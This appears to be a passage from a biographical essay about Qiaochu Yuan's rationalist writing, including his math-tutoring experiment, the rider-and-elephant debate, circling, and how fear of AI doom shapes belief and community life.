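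*The Math Learning Experiment*, which he posted that March, was closer to research. Yuan and some volunteers gathered a group of CFAR alumni and had half of them tutor the other half in mathematics, including computer science. He wanted to see where the learners became confused, frustrated or afraid. He also wondered whether learning mathematics in a certain way could teach people to work out for themselves how something works and then act on their conclusions, without deferring to conventional opinion. He thought Yudkowsky, Critch and Soares were unusually good at this, and all three had strong technical backgrounds.

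The pairs chose their own topics, including the Pythagorean theorem and proofs in linear algebra, and worked for three rounds of 30 to 40 minutes. Yuan had planned to move around and observe all of them, but he kept arriving in the middle of conversations he couldn't follow. He concluded that the rounds were too short and that he had learned less about the skill than he had hoped. The last round had too many learners, so he asked the extra ones to sit with a pair, keep track of the discussion and slow the tutor down when the learner looked confused. People told him this was extremely helpful.

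The group also discussed why textbooks can be unsatisfying even for readers who follow every proof. Yuan answered that mathematicians work hard to find the right definitions, but textbooks present them as if there were nothing to explain. Students almost never practise inventing their own, although researchers have to. He said that much of his blogging was an attempt to supply the missing reasons, and that he had taken about four years to find a reason that satisfied him for the definition of a chain complex.

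Yuan expected the learners to leave the event feeling that they could do mathematics, but he hadn't measured whether they did. One commenter was exasperated that he hadn't asked participants what they had learned or how useful the sessions were. Yuan agreed that he should have, and said he hadn't thought of it. He also hadn't asked much about whether any of them thought they were bad at mathematics, so he couldn't tell whether the event had changed their minds.

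Other readers questioned the larger idea, because people who already think well may be more likely to choose technical subjects. Yuan said he didn't hold his view very strongly, but thought it more worth testing because it gave him something to try. If he taught mathematics well to many people and they still didn't acquire the skill, that would be an important negative result. His own case suggests that mathematics isn't enough. He had been good at it for years, but wrote that his first CFAR workshop "unlocked" him, because it first occurred to him there that he could enjoy using the same abilities on anything else.

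## Post-rationalist writing and fear of AI doom

Post-rationalists have no agreed doctrine. Most think that explicit reasoning is only one part of thinking well and that rationalists neglect the rest, but they disagree about what follows from this. *Metarationality* (2017), a blogger's introduction to a closely related set of ideas, mentions the view, which few rationalists would dispute, that a formal system of beliefs may work badly in some contexts.

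The psychologist Robert Kegan's theory that adults develop through a series of stages is more divisive. Some people place rationalism at one stage and their own outlook at the next. The blogger found the theory strangely compelling but admitted that the evidence for it was unimpressive, and called it a "total PR disaster" with everyone else. The blogger thought people were right to want to run away when told that they disagree only because they haven't developed far enough. That answer also protects the theory from criticism, since any objection can be dismissed as a sign that the critic is at an earlier stage.

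### The rider and the elephant

Yuan's change of view began in February 2018, when he asked on LessWrong which part of the mind people mean by "I". *Are you the rider or the elephant?* uses a popular metaphor in which the deliberate System 2 is the rider and the intuitive System 1 is the elephant. CFAR wanted the two to work as a team, but many people Yuan met at its introductory workshops seemed to treat their elephants as "annoying pets" to manage so that the rider could get on with life. He identified mostly with his elephant and thought of his rider as at best a helpful adviser. Five years earlier, in his first CFAR review, he had treated emotions as data for a reasoner to use.

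His example was someone who wants to work but ends up watching television. Yuan identified with the part that was trying to get something it wanted from the television. He distrusted the part that wanted to work, because he thought most of its wishes came from "Moloch", LessWrong's nickname for competitive pressures that push people to do things none of them wants. So he generally didn't feel guilty about watching.

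A reader posted a comic mocking the idea that people should do whatever they feel like. Yuan compared such urges to pica, a craving to eat things that aren't food. The need is real but the craving is for the wrong thing, and he thought people had to train themselves to listen properly. The reader pointed out that Yuan had defended watching television, when he could have defended looking for something more satisfying than work.

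The comparison with pica is reasonable, but it implies a larger role for the rider than Yuan allowed. If the elephant can be wrong about what would satisfy it, someone has to guess at the underlying need, try something else and check whether it helped, and much of that is slow, deliberate thinking.

Other readers criticised the metaphor of the rider and the elephant. One thought Yuan was imagining some third thing that chooses which of the two to be. Yuan denied this but accepted that his framing was off. He meant that System 1 is what actually does things, and that "I" should refer to it. Another reader preferred a troop of monkeys with one talkative monkey loosely in charge, and said a person is the whole troop. Yuan agreed that System 1 is "a whole bunch of stuff", but still thought people who identify with System 2 were a recognisable group.

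A third reader reported dividing System 1 itself, treating some impulses as their own and others as foreign. Yuan thought this might be closer to what he meant, which was that people disown the parts of themselves whose wants feel alien. These concessions largely undermine the choice in his title. His observation about the workshops still holds, because people can mistreat a disowned want however many parts the mind has.

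### Communicating without words

Yuan also believed that some important things "can only be communicated elephant-to-elephant", and he wasn't sure that LessWrong wanted such communication. He had encountered it in circling, a practice in which a group sits together and talks about what people notice in themselves and each other. In a later comment, he explained that paying attention to each other or ignoring each other is enough to stir up reactions in a circle. A calm facilitator can then help someone notice how a physical sensation leads to a feeling and a thought. With a less skilled facilitator, the reactions stay unresolved, and at worst the session retraumatises people.

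One reader of the 2018 post held that the rider can understand anything, given a good enough explanation. Yuan suggested a weaker possibility, that people can sometimes show what they can't yet explain. For most of history nobody understood colour vision, but everyone could show each other red objects. The reader answered that words can still convey a good deal about red, for example that it is an attribute the listener can't see, similar to the difference between green and blue. Both points seem right. A written description of swimming can be accurate, but nobody learns to swim from it alone. Swimmers find out quickly whether they have learned, though, and it is less obvious how anyone would find out that a circle had taught them something false.

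Another commenter had a similar worry, and compared the conscious mind to a company's public relations department. They were happy with smiles and music lessons but objected to practices that ask people to suppress it, because the practice itself is often the first thing people stop criticising. They preferred debate, which tests verbal skills against resistance, as some martial arts test fighting skills. Yuan replied that people do go through a bad phase with authentic relating, the family of exercises that includes circling, but that he was mostly out of it and had become stronger and more fun to be with.

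Another participant thought that Yuan and at least two other people had become more fun to be around, and that at least two more had become much worse company, probably because of these practices. The participant admitted that the overall effect might be noise. So few cases are very weak evidence. Yuan's idea of a bad phase also has the same weakness as the stage theory, because a believer can say that anyone who got worse is still in that phase.

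### Motives and the mission

The last post in Yuan's LessWrong list is from March 2018, but he kept commenting. One comment replies to a post from February 2019, and the others described below seem to come from about the same period.

In 2014 Yuan had called many of CFAR's techniques a chore. He now wrote that over the years he had become averse to every one he tried, and he doubted he was alone. He explained this with the idea of a "meta-issue", a habit that stops people from examining their other problems. The commenter who introduced the term had worked with clients so keen to be good students that they couldn't report accurately whether a method was helping. Yuan thought CFAR had never dealt with such habits systematically. That may be so, but tedium would also explain why people stop using a technique, and he didn't say how to tell whether tedium or a meta-issue was the cause.

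In the 2019 comment on willpower, Yuan described an "inner tyrant", an internal copy of the parents and teachers who once made a child do things. Obeying it can keep life running smoothly for a long time, but other parts of the person may then rebel, and any use of willpower feels like giving in to the tyrant.

He was more hopeful about intentions shared by a group. At authentic relating workshops, someone asks whether everyone agrees to hold an intention, and people raise their hands and look around to see that the others have agreed. Afterwards they remind each other of it and reward those who follow through. Yuan found that this took almost no willpower. By then he thought "it's group rationality or nothing" and had given up on solitary self-improvement.

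But Yuan wrote, probably in 2019, that he had mostly given up on the Berkeley community as a village. He was commenting on *The relationship between the village and the mission*, a LessWrong post that separates the community's social life (the village) from its effort to solve the world's hardest problems (the mission), which for many members meant the danger from AI. He thought the community had attracted people who were bad at village life, and he saw something "toxic / dysfunctional" in it that had to do with how the mission affected people's psychologies. He did not explain the problem in his comment, but he had set out his reasons in a 20-page document that he shared with some people but did not publish.

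Other commenters on the post suggested two ways a mission could do harm, neither of which requires anyone to be afraid of AI. One wrote that when people's income depends on a cause, an attack on the cause feels like an attack on their ability to feed themselves, especially if their home depends on it too. Another cited the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby, who argued that groups formed around factual beliefs have trouble changing them. A member who doubts the scientific claim that unites a group risks losing friends and job offers, whereas a political party united by supernatural beliefs can change its mind about the climate without anyone being disloyal.

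Yuan listed several needs that can drive ambitious people, such as wanting to be special, to be liked or to have power. He suggested watching what they turn to when a project fails, since someone who mainly wanted to feel special will look for another way to do so. He considered compassion the cleanest motive he had found, and he was "quite concerned" that it didn't drive most of the ambition among rationalists, himself included, and effective altruists, a neighbouring movement that tries to do as much good as possible. He based all this on his own experience and on watching others, especially in circles, where people probably talk about hidden needs more than they do elsewhere. A vain researcher can also do useful work, but motives matter more when that work is dull or earns no credit, because a vain researcher and a compassionate one would then choose differently.

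### Fear and the danger itself

Yuan later wrote on Twitter, now X, as QiaochuYuan. No readable copy of his threads about AI doom was found, so the views described here come from his writing on LessWrong.

There he had argued that timelines, or estimates of how soon transformative AI will arrive, should affect ordinary decisions, such as whether to save for retirement or have children. For several years he had asked people whether they were saving for retirement, to see who acted on what they said. This fits advice Qiaochu_Yuan gave in another comment, to ask what people do before asking what they believe.

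Yuan had never used a model to produce his own timeline. He consulted his intuitions, for example by imagining that thirty years had passed with everyone still alive and noticing how surprised he felt. A commenter suspected that estimates made this way would mostly follow social incentives, since System 1 is very sensitive to them. Yuan said it didn't feel like that to him, but conceded that he had given no evidence beyond his word. He later wrote that he no longer felt the same way about timelines and had come to think that estimates were mostly noise. This isn't a claim that AI is safe, since a noisy estimate can be too late as easily as too early.

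Valentine Smith, who taught CFAR's "againstness" unit, has argued at greater length that fear distorts how people think about AI. These are his views, not Yuan's. In the LessWrong post *Here's the exit*, he compared the dread of AI to an addiction. Alcohol numbs a feeling the drinker can't bear but doesn't remove its cause, so the feeling returns and the drinker drinks again. He thought worrying about the end of the world could work the same way for people with an older pain unrelated to AI, and that getting sober meant facing that pain. He saw basically no point in someone working on AI risk until they had dissolved the pattern, or could at least notice it starting and reliably stop it from taking over.

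Some readers recognised themselves. One said it would once have been tremendously good advice for them, but they still thought AI might kill everyone. Another said their inner experience wasn't like this "even a little", but they still expected AI to wipe out humanity. So people can go on believing that AI may kill everyone after their fear has passed, and some believe it without the fear.

A third reader agreed that decisions made in deep fear often turn out badly, but rejected the choice between getting sober and staying drunk. This reader thought people can do good work on AI risk while they gradually come to terms with their emotions, and expected that almost everyone who did important work in the past was partway through that process. This seems right, and Valentine's condition could also do harm because, as others in the discussion noted, people can get stuck trying to heal themselves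 before they do anything else, just as they can get stuck on AI.

Valentine's 2025 post, *Consider chilling out in 2028*, is more careful. He asked readers to "address the doom feeling differently, not to ignore the real problem". He argued that people resist talking about the feeling because doing so seems to make the danger less serious, and that they can always reply, correctly, that the danger is real. A commenter objected that an argument is no less sound because a traumatised person makes it. Valentine answered that arguments for the danger don't show how much of the belief's spread is due to something like trauma.

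Both are correct, because they were answering different questions. Take someone so frightened that they would come to believe in AI doom with a probability of 80% whether or not the danger was real (the figure is invented). What their belief adds to the evidence depends on the ratio

P(belief | danger) / P(belief | no danger) = 0.8 / 0.8 = 1.

If someone is equally likely to believe in a danger whether or not it is real, their belief leaves the odds of danger unchanged. A calmer person might have an 80% chance of believing in a real danger and a 20% chance of believing in an imaginary one, so learning that they believe in it should multiply the odds by four. Widespread fear is therefore a good reason to give less weight to the number of worried people, but it can't lower the odds below where they started. Showing that people overstate the danger would require examining what AI systems can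 do and how well their developers can control them. Fear can also lead people to dismiss a danger because they can't bear to think about it.

Fear of AI doom has caused some rationalists real distress. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people with links to troubled groups on the edges of the community for *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), which doesn't mention Yuan. Brennan considers the community as a whole "remarkably functional" but counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, and says some of these groups did serious harm. The stakes of AI made some members feel that every detail of their lives mattered to the fate of humanity. Others thought their own problems were keeping them from preventing extinction and would have done anything to fix them.

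Yuan had seen part of this risk. In another comment, he reasoned that most habits people absorb from their culture aren't obviously harmful, because they have survived a long process of selection. Rationalists question all of them. He called this a "high-variance strategy" that can leave people much better off or lead them into a cult, and he thought most people were reasonable to avoid it.

Brennan's findings are less favourable to Yuan's remedies. Groups that wrote software, published papers or built things tended to stay healthy, while groups that spent many hours on their members' psychology tended not to. Brennan mentions circling as one example of the Bay Area's wider preoccupation with how the mind works. The interviews can't show whether the unhappiness or the focus on psychology came first, since unhappy groups have more feelings to discuss. But they suggest that frightened people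 should be careful about treating their fear with long, tense conversations about it.

One of Brennan's interviewees, Mike Blume, was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined an early rationalist group house. He used to get himself out of bed by thinking that the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. He learned, partly because the people around him helped, and he now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health.
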